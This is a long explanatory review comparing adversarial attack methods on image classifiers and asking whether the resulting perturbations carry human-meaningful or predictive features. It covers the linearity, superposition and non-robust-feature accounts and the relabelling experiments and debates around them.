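# Do adversarial perturbations look like meaningful features? A comparison across attack methods

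## What an adversarial perturbation is and what it could mean for one to look meaningful

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, choose the wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness and that the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Much of the research since then concerns security, specifically how to compute such changes and how to build classifiers that withstand them. A smaller body of work examines what the perturbation looks like. Subtracting the original image from the altered one and brightening the difference produces a picture that usually resembles television static. Some researchers nevertheless report shapes in these pictures, and they disagree about where the shapes come from.

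In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) printed side-by-side pictures of the perturbations that three attacks (algorithms that compute perturbations) produced for one photograph of a shark. The attacks were BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and the network was ResNet-50, a standard classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. All three pictures look like noise to a person, but the noise differs between them. Across the 200 test images, the average cosine similarity between perturbations from different attacks was between 0.13 and 0.31, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. When the researchers averaged the shark perturbations from 270 networks, the contour of a shark appeared.

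*Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a different result from comparing two attacks that each made a network label a photograph of an ostrich as a unicycle. The Carlini-Wagner attack altered almost every part of the photograph. StrAttack, which Xu and colleagues designed, altered only a few parts, and they found that the altered region matched the frame of a unicycle.

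A viewer who already knows the answer may see a unicycle in that picture only because they expect one. When two attacks give different pictures for the same image and network, it is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from the attack. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) reports that others took the noise-like look of perturbations as a sign that networks represent images in a way misaligned with human perception. The paper argues against this using perturbations in which it finds human-meaningful patterns.

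### Images, scores and gradients

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a vector $x$ with $hw$ entries between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three entries per pixel, so a 224 by 224 colour image is a vector of 150,528 numbers. The network uses $x$ to compute one score for each class $c$, called the logit $Z(x)_c$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

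An adversarial image is $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Each entry of $\delta$ is the amount the attack adds to the corresponding entry of $x$, and is negative where the attack lowers the value.

For each input value, the input gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. The gradient has as many entries as the image, so we can display it as a picture. Attacks often use the gradient of the loss $J(x, y)$, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Since many attacks build $\delta$ from gradients, noise in the gradient can end up in the perturbation. Menn and colleagues suspect that this is one reason for the static.

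Researchers use four norms to measure how small a perturbation is. The table gives all four norms for two invented perturbations, one that spreads its change over many values and one that concentrates it in a single place.

| Norm | What it measures | 100 changes of 0.01 | One change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 100 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 1.0 | 0.1 |
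| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The two perturbations are equally large in the L2 norm, but the spread-out one is ten times smaller in L-infinity and a hundred times larger in L0. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than individual colour values for L0.) An L-infinity limit lets an attack change every pixel, while a tight L0 limit forces it to leave most of them unchanged, so the choice of norm partly determines how a perturbation looks, regardless of the network. Carlini and Wagner also say that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

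Attacks can also be targeted, which means they succeed only if the model outputs one chosen wrong label $t$, or untargeted, which means any wrong label will do. This affects what a picture of the perturbation could show, if anything. A targeted attack that changes the label from "ostrich" to "unicycle" may have to add some features of a unicycle, but an untargeted attack could succeed just by weakening the features of the ostrich.

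### Two problems an attack can solve

A minimal-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the untargeted form in essentially this way:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $p$ is 0, 1, 2 or infinity, $n$ is the number of input values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. A fixed-budget attack starts from a size limit $\epsilon$ and does as much damage as it can inside it:

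$$\max_{\delta}\ J(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

For a targeted attack, the condition in the minimal-norm problem becomes $C(x+\delta) = t$, and the fixed-budget attack minimises $J(x+\delta, t)$ instead.

The minimal-norm problem solves for the size of $\delta$, whereas the fixed-budget problem sets a limit on it in advance. Enlarging $\delta$ after the label has flipped doesn't help a minimal-norm attack, so its images tend to lie just across the boundary between two labels. A fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss within its limit, even after the label has flipped.

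Minimal-norm and fixed-budget attacks can produce perturbations of very different sizes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared its minimal-norm attack with the fast gradient sign method, which uses a fixed budget, on the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, while those from fast gradient sign averaged 4.7%, about 25 times as much. The comparison somewhat disadvantages fast gradient sign, because it used the same budget for every image, set large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

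Nobody can write down an exact solution to either problem for a deep network, so every attack is an approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues point out that different solvers, or even different settings of one solver, may return different perturbations for the same image. Pictures of two perturbations can therefore differ even when both attacks address the same problem on the same network.

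Neither formula includes a term for how $\delta$ looks to a person. Any shape visible in a picture of $\delta$ therefore comes from the network, the photograph, the norm or solver, or the way $\delta$ is displayed.

### The attacks by name

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value up or down by the same amount in a single step, according to the sign of the gradient. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), also known as iterative gradient sign, takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for this procedure. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) explains that the researchers who made PGD standard regard BIM as its L-infinity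 version. All three are fixed-budget attacks.

The other attacks search for a small perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget. DeepFool treats the decision boundaries near the image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. It has L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. The elastic-net attack in *EAD* (2017) measures size by a mix of the L1 and L2 norms, which favours leaving many values unchanged. SparseFool, which is related to DeepFool, searches for a perturbation that changes few pixels. StrAttack adds a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective that pushes the perturbation to zero across whole blocks of pixels.

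### Making a perturbation visible

A perturbation has to be rescaled before people can see it properly. Menn and colleagues ran BIM with a budget of 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, so the perturbation's entries run from −0.02 to 0.02. A screen cannot show the negative entries, and the positive ones would be nearly black. The simplest fix is to multiply every entry by 25 and add 0.5, so that the entries fill the range from 0 to 1 and mid-grey means "no change".

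Some papers display perturbations in other ways. For untargeted attacks, Menn and colleagues flip the sign of the perturbation and match its mean and spread to those of natural images. Xu and colleagues draw a heat map of the perturbation's strength in each block of pixels, which shows where the change is but not what it looks like. Researchers choose the scaling factor, sign and colours, and these choices can affect what viewers see in the picture.

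### Three senses of "meaningful"

Researchers can mean at least three different things when they call a perturbation meaningful, interpretable or full of features. Suppose an attack has made a network label a photograph of a dog on a lawn as "cat".

A perturbation is recognisable if a person can name what it depicts. Menn and colleagues tested this by asking participants to pick a label for each perturbation from a list of 20 classes. Suppose the perturbation of the dog photograph is a faint letter K in the sky, which fools the network through some accident of its weights. Anyone could name the K, but it is nowhere near the dog, and it doesn't help predict the label of a new photograph because the letter is equally common in photographs of cats and dogs.

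The perturbation is on-object if it is concentrated on the part of the image that shows the object. A patch of random speckle that exactly fills the outline of the dog's head would be on-object only, because nobody could name anything in the speckle itself and no such speckle accompanies cats or dogs in other photographs.

Measuring this requires a way to locate the object in the image. Menn and colleagues used outlines that people had drawn pixel by pixel. Xu and colleagues used saliency maps, which are images that mark the input positions with the most influence on a model's output. The simplest kind uses the input gradient and shows a pixel as brighter when the score responds faster to changes in it. Xu and colleagues used an adversarial saliency map, which is made for targeted attacks and rates each pixel by how much changing it would raise the target label's score and lower the original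 label's score.

They also used the class activation map (CAM), which is coarser. By its late layers, a convolutional network, the kind most common in image recognition, has turned the image into a stack of small grids, each showing where a certain pattern occurs. A CAM adds up these grids, weighting each by how much it contributes to the score of one class, and stretches the sum back over the photograph. This produces a blurred patch over the regions that the network uses as evidence for that class. Xu and colleagues call a perturbation interpretable when its strength falls inside the regions these maps highlight, and they use a score to measure this.

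An object's outline and a saliency map can disagree. If a network relies on the lawn to recognise dogs, its CAM for "dog" will highlight the lawn, and a perturbation of the lawn will match the map but not the dog's outline.

A perturbation is predictive if its pattern correlates with the correct label on new natural images, whether or not people can see it. Suppose that most people photograph their cats indoors, where poor light makes photos slightly grainier, and that an attack adds this grain to the lawn in a photo of a dog. A viewer sees nothing recognizable in the grain, and the dog itself is unchanged, but the perturbation is still predictive because the same grain correlates with the label "cat" in unaltered photos.

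One can test for this without looking at any images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which sorts adversarial images by whether they use such patterns, starts from the expectation that if a new network trains on adversarial images under their wrong target labels and then does well on the original test set, the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

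The word "feature" adds to the confusion. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature as a learned property that helps the network classify images, such as cat ears. It calls a feature non-robust if a tiny perturbation can switch the label it is linked to, and describes such features as generally unrecognisable to people and noise-like in isolation. Two researchers can therefore both be right when one says a perturbation consists of features and the other says the same perturbation looks like nothing.

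### Four views

On one view, a perturbation is a sum of many small, unrelated changes, each negligible alone, and it looks like noise because it depicts nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues made the classic argument for this view, based on the near-linear behaviour of networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a newer account, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and attacks exploit the overlap between them.

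Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that perturbations carry features which are predictive but which people cannot see.

Menn and colleagues hold that recognisable features are present in the perturbations of ordinary networks, and that noise and gaps hide them.

The remaining view is that the model's training is the cause. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images, produces robust models. Several groups have found that the gradients and perturbations of such models make more sense to people. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, include this result among the facts that an explanation has to cover.

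The four views are partly compatible. If some adversarial images draw on predictive patterns and others do not, then the unrelated-changes view and the view of Ilyas and colleagues could each be right about some of the images. Menn and colleagues attribute the effect of adversarial training to the removal of noise from the gradient, which would make the training view a consequence of their own. The views conflict most over whether the shark's contour was already in the static from a single network or takes 270 networks to create.

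## The view that perturbations are sums of many small unrelated changes

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a class's score. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to an image of $n$ values then changes the score by

$$w^\top(x+\delta)-w^\top x=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial images on this sum. Under an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every input value changes by the full $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. The rise therefore grows with the size of the image even though $\epsilon$ stays the same.

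If a colour image has 150,528 input values, every weight has size 0.01, and every value changes by 1/255 (a single brightness step), each change shifts the score by about 0.00004. If every change has the sign that raises the score, the shifts add up to 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. That would raise a class's probability from 1% to about 79% if the other scores did not change. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, and the probability stays at about 1%.

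On this view, perturbations can look like noise because each input value contributes only a tiny share of the effect, so no part of the picture has to stand out. Whether each pixel goes up or down depends only on the sign of its weight, and the signs of neighbouring weights need not form a shape. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the model responds to a faint signal that happens to match its weights even when much stronger signals are present.

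They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which it did with an error rate of 1.6%. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit, and this perturbation raised the error rate to 99%. Yet the perturbation, which is a map of the signs of the weights, did not look to them as if it was related to 3s and 7s. Its static-like appearance cannot be the result of a poor solver or the complications of a deep network. Some of it may come from the sign step, which changes a pixel with almost no weight as much as the most informative one.

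The gap between 5.9 and 0.015 suggests that a perturbation can look like noise without being noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit-recognising network on images with random noise and another on adversarial images. Fast gradient sign images fooled the noise-trained network 86.2% of the time, but the adversarially trained one only 17.9%.

Deep networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the sum above still works roughly if the slope changes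 only a little at each crossing, and one step along the initial gradient could hardly fool so many networks if the slope changed completely. But the finding does rule out the simpler assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region.

### How overlapping features add up

The linearity argument is about pixels and does not specify what the weights respond to. The superposition account applies similar arithmetic to features inside the network.

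A layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, $h$. Researchers who use this account assume that each feature corresponds to a direction $v_i$ in the space of such lists, and that $h$ is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ with which its feature is present. If the directions have length 1, a later layer can read off feature $j$ by taking a dot product:

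$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the correct answer. The second is interference, the amount that other features add to the reading because their directions overlap with $v_j$. Perpendicular directions do not interfere, but a 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores 100 features there, their directions must overlap, and the typical overlap (the root mean square) is at least 0.2.

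Networks can tolerate this interference because an ordinary image activates few features at a time. The interference stays small, and the network can learn a negative offset that suppresses it. But an attack can activate features in combinations that ordinary images never contain.

Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the target's reading, which is negligible. Activating all 100 by the same amount adds 0.5, even if the target itself is absent. If the signs of the activations were random, the typical total would be 0.05.

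How much an attack gains from this depends on the norm. If each feature has its own input value, an attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 can raise the target by only 0.05 directly, but by 0.5 through the other 100 features. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, either route alone raises the target by 0.5, and the best perturbation combines them to raise it by about 0.71.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) anticipated this idea by tracing some adversarial images to "small dense mixtures" that build up in a network's weights during training. As *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates it, a hidden neuron's weights consist of a large share of one feature and very small shares of many others. A perturbation can leave the main feature alone and act through the small shares. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) later linked vulnerability to the number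 of features a small artificial network packs into each dimension. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, but the paper does not speculate on how far this explains adversarial images in practice.

### Raising and lowering superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took up that question. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their toy model receives 100 feature values, squeezes them into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct all 100:

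$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ holds the learned offsets. An attack on this model adds a perturbation to the input to spoil the reconstruction. The perturbation's L2 norm is 10% of an average input's. Because the features are known, Gorton and Lewis could calculate how many the model stored per dimension.

They first changed the amount of superposition by training 30 models on data of different sparsity. When most feature values are zero, interference rarely does harm, so the model stores more features. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this would hide the effect rather than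 create it, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to use.

Gorton and Lewis then trained models on an even mix of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary models. In the pair of models they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Clean inputs activated few interfering features in either model, while adversarial inputs activated many in the ordinary model only. Robust models were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so something besides the number of features per dimension must affect robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

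Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet18, a fairly small ImageNet network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. With the number of active directions held fixed, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust models' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition (less overlap between features) and could think of no other cause. But robust training might also confine the activations to fewer dimensions, which could make them easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap less.

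They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activates. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, which fits the idea that attacks activate many features at once. For fast gradient sign images, it was only 128. Fast gradient sign is the weaker attack, but if its successes also depend on many interfering features, one would expect a larger increase.

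It is also not quite clear which network the reported stage widths describe. The paper lists 256 to 2,048 for the four stages, but ResNet18 ends in 512 dimensions, and 2,048 is the width of the larger ResNet-50. All the ResNet18 evidence concerns the effect of robustness on superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and test whether robustness changes as a result.

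Later work suggests that robust training doesn't always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" from how evenly activity spreads over the dictionary (ten equally active entries count as ten, and rarely active ones add little). In small networks that told two classes apart, adversarial training increased the count, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it cut the count by as much as 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the early layers lost effective features while the deeper layers gained them. Perhaps ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is hard enough to force a reduction, which would make the two papers' results consistent for Gorton and Lewis's networks. But if a network can become more robust while packing in more features, superposition can't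 be the only source of its vulnerability.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features the toy model loses under adversarial training. He made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at every sparsity he tried, which would connect the superposition account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. However, the strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the amplitude, so dropping the weak features added almost no error, and the clean result is partly due to how he built the data.

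### Predicting a perturbation from the overlaps

If interference causes the vulnerability, the overlaps between features should determine the perturbation. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the published version of the 2025 preprint *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

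They began with an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ numbers through a matrix $W_e$ and then computes a score for each of $k$ classes, using a direction $w_c$ for class $c$. When $k$ is larger than $m$, these directions have to overlap. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the attack has to raise the difference between their scores, which a perturbation $\delta$ changes by $(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. Under an L2 limit this is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the vector that multiplies it:

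$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

A perturbation that follows the formula changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, including classes that play no part in the attack. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in a plane. Classes 1 and 2 point along the two axes, and the attack moves an input from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 points halfway between them, its overlaps with the two cancel and the attack does not change its evidence. If class 3 instead points 45 degrees below the first axis, the attack strongly reduces its evidence. Both networks have two dimensions and three classes, so the different results come only from how the class directions are arranged.

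PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula, compared with zero for random directions. This is weaker support than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients. The results without compression are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. In a separate test with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

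Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Most were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. For each attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the image towards or away from every class. They compared these shifts with the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. One attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse".

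Part of this correlation is built in, because each class score is a dot product of $w_c$ with the narrow layer, so classes with similar directions have similar gradients. Still, a correlation of 0.89 after all the non-linear layers between the pixels and the scores means that an attack's side effects are far from random. A high correlation can also arise without a narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

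The overlaps do not explain how vulnerable these image classifiers are overall. Increasing the number of dimensions from two to ten gave the network plenty of room for its ten classes and raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack at an L-infinity limit of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, but these experiments measured only the classes at the end. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

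### Does the view predict noise?

Gorton and Lewis list the noise-like look of perturbations among the facts that superposition could explain. They suggest that attacks work through many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. Neither they nor Stevinson and colleagues tested whether perturbations look noisier when superposition is stronger.

The linearity argument allows perturbations to look like noise, but it doesn't require them to. If the weights for "shark" formed a smooth picture of a shark, the best perturbation would show the shark's outline, and the sum would still be 5.9. The argument predicts noise only if the weights themselves look like noise. They did for the 3s and 7s, but the arithmetic doesn't require this, and the clearer gradients of robust models suggest that training can change it.

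Superposition explains a little more, because a sum of a hundred unrelated shapes is unlikely to depict anything. But the sum need not look like static. Adding pictures cannot produce finer detail than they already contain, so a hundred faint, smooth shapes would add up to a blotchy cloud. Taking the sign of every value would turn the cloud into patches with sharp edges, not speckle that varies from one pixel to the next. The fine grain must come from the shapes themselves or from noise in the gradient, and superposition does not establish which.

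The parts are also probably related. Stevinson and colleagues found that their image classifiers tended to place similar classes, such as "cat" and "dog", near each other, and that networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes in much the same way. An attack aimed at "dog" would then draw on "cat" as well, and the sum might look vaguely like an animal. On the artificial task, the arrangement depended on the data. When input values varied independently, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. That figure rose to 98% when a fixed pattern of correlations linked all the classes.

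Real networks are not all at the independent end of this range. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve digit-recognising networks and found that perturbations made to fool just one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations aimed at the whole group. So much of what looks like static is common to networks that learned from the same images. This counts against the view that a perturbation is an accident of one network's weights. The superposition account can accommodate the result, but it can accommodate both perturbations that average away across networks and perturbations that leave a visible shape, so either outcome is poor evidence for it.

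A perturbation can be a sum of real features even if it doesn't look like anything. On the artificial task, every changed value is evidence for a particular class, and the formula gives the sign and relative size of each change, but the changes look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the overlaps. In an image classifier, even the individual parts would be harder to recognise, because an attack activates an "ear" feature through whichever pixel changes raise it fastest, and these need not look like an ear. The perturbation could therefore be unrecognisable but still predictive, and Gorton and Lewis use this possibility to explain why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images.

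## The view that perturbations carry predictive features people cannot see

The experiment with relabelled adversarial images is the main evidence for a different view, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They start from the idea that ordinary training only reduces a classifier's errors. If the grain of a photograph predicts "cat" as well as the ears do, training does not favour the ears. The network will use both, and an attack can fool it by changing only the grain.

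### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with a label $y$ that is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

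It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attack can make its correlation with the label negative.

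Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1. A measurement of ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A measurement of grain averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the usefulness of each measurement, meaning its correlation with the label, is 0.71 for ear shape and 0.89 for grain. An attack that can shift either measurement by 0.2 lowers the correlation to 0.57 for ear shape and −0.89 for grain, so grain is non-robust even though it is the better predictor without an attack.

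Ilyas and colleagues also analyse data of this kind, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. When the measurements vary independently within a class, the most accurate linear classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance. That gives the ears a weight of 1 and the grain a weight of 40, so an attack with an L2 limit changes the grain 40 times as much as the ears. The linearity argument predicts noise-like perturbations only if the weights are noise-like, and it doesn't explain where such weights come from. This example suggests they can arise because training puts the largest weights on faint patterns that vary little within a class. In photographs, those patterns may well be fine-grained.

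### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues ran their experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they then chose a wrong target class and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD, with an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. They labeled the perturbed image with the target class, so a photograph that still plainly showed a dog might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

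The targets were chosen in two ways. Random relabelling gives each image a random target. Fixed relabelling moves each class to the next one on the list, so every CIFAR-10 cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
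| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original test images.

Under random relabelling, what a person sees in the image gives no clue to its label, so the new network has to learn from the perturbations. Its high accuracy suggests that a perturbation towards "cat" contains patterns that also accompany cats in unaltered photographs, even if it looks like static. If the perturbations instead exploited an accident of the first network's weights, such as a sensitivity to some speckle that never occurs in photographs, the new network would learn that this speckle means "cat", find it in no test image, and do no better than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make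 this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics.

Fixed relabelling is a harder test, because the visible content now predicts the wrong label perfectly. A network that relied on the visible content would label a clean photograph of a cat "deer". On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust model instead, whose answers seldom change under such small perturbations. A network trained on those images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%.

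In a related experiment, the researchers altered random photographs until a standard network's last layer before the class scores responded to each one as it did to a different photograph. They then gave each altered image that other photograph's label. The altered images mostly still resembled the photographs they started from, yet a network trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

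### Visible features can leak into the perturbations

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), shows that random relabelling can let a new network learn from ordinary robust features as well.

Engstrom and colleagues explain how a network can learn from these perturbations, using the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attack can shift by at most 0.1. Under random relabelling, each label covers equal numbers of cats and dogs, so the feature averages zero under both labels before the attack. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog". A new network can learn this small difference and use it on clean photographs, where the feature is ten times stronger. Under fixed relabelling, every image labelled "cat"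 shows a dog, so the feature still averages −0.9 under that label after the attack, and a network that learns from it will get clean images wrong.

To measure the leak, Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images after random relabelling and 6.8%, worse than guessing, after fixed relabelling. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share than he suggests. He also calls his figure a weak lower bound, since the features of a deep robust network might leak more. The results from random relabelling therefore overstate the role of hidden patterns by an unknown amount, and those from fixed relabelling are better evidence.

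Eric Wallace raised a different doubt in his comment. The first network learned from correct labels, and every label in the new training set is the one this network gives to the perturbed image. The new network may therefore just be copying the first, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that it cannot be copying weights, because networks with other architectures learn from the same images. If it is copying features, that is what they claim happens, and it would classify natural photographs poorly if those features didn't hold there. This seems right to me about predictive content, because the first network can affect the second only through the perturbed images.

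### Adversarial images that carry no such features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that fail the relabelling test. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, $f$, and ten more from different random starts, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$. His attack keeps within a fixed budget, like PGD, but minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

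The first term pushes $f$ towards the target label $t$. The second penalises any change that makes the other ten networks less sure of the correct label $y$. A pattern that really accompanies the target class should affect all eleven networks, so the second term works against it and leaves the attack to exploit the peculiarities of $f$. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and fixed relabelling, Nakkiran found the following:

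| Measurement | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A freshly trained network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images gives the correct label on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the shifted label on clean images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations almost always fool the network they were made for, but a new network learns nothing useful about the classes from them. It instead learns to associate the visible content with the shifted labels.

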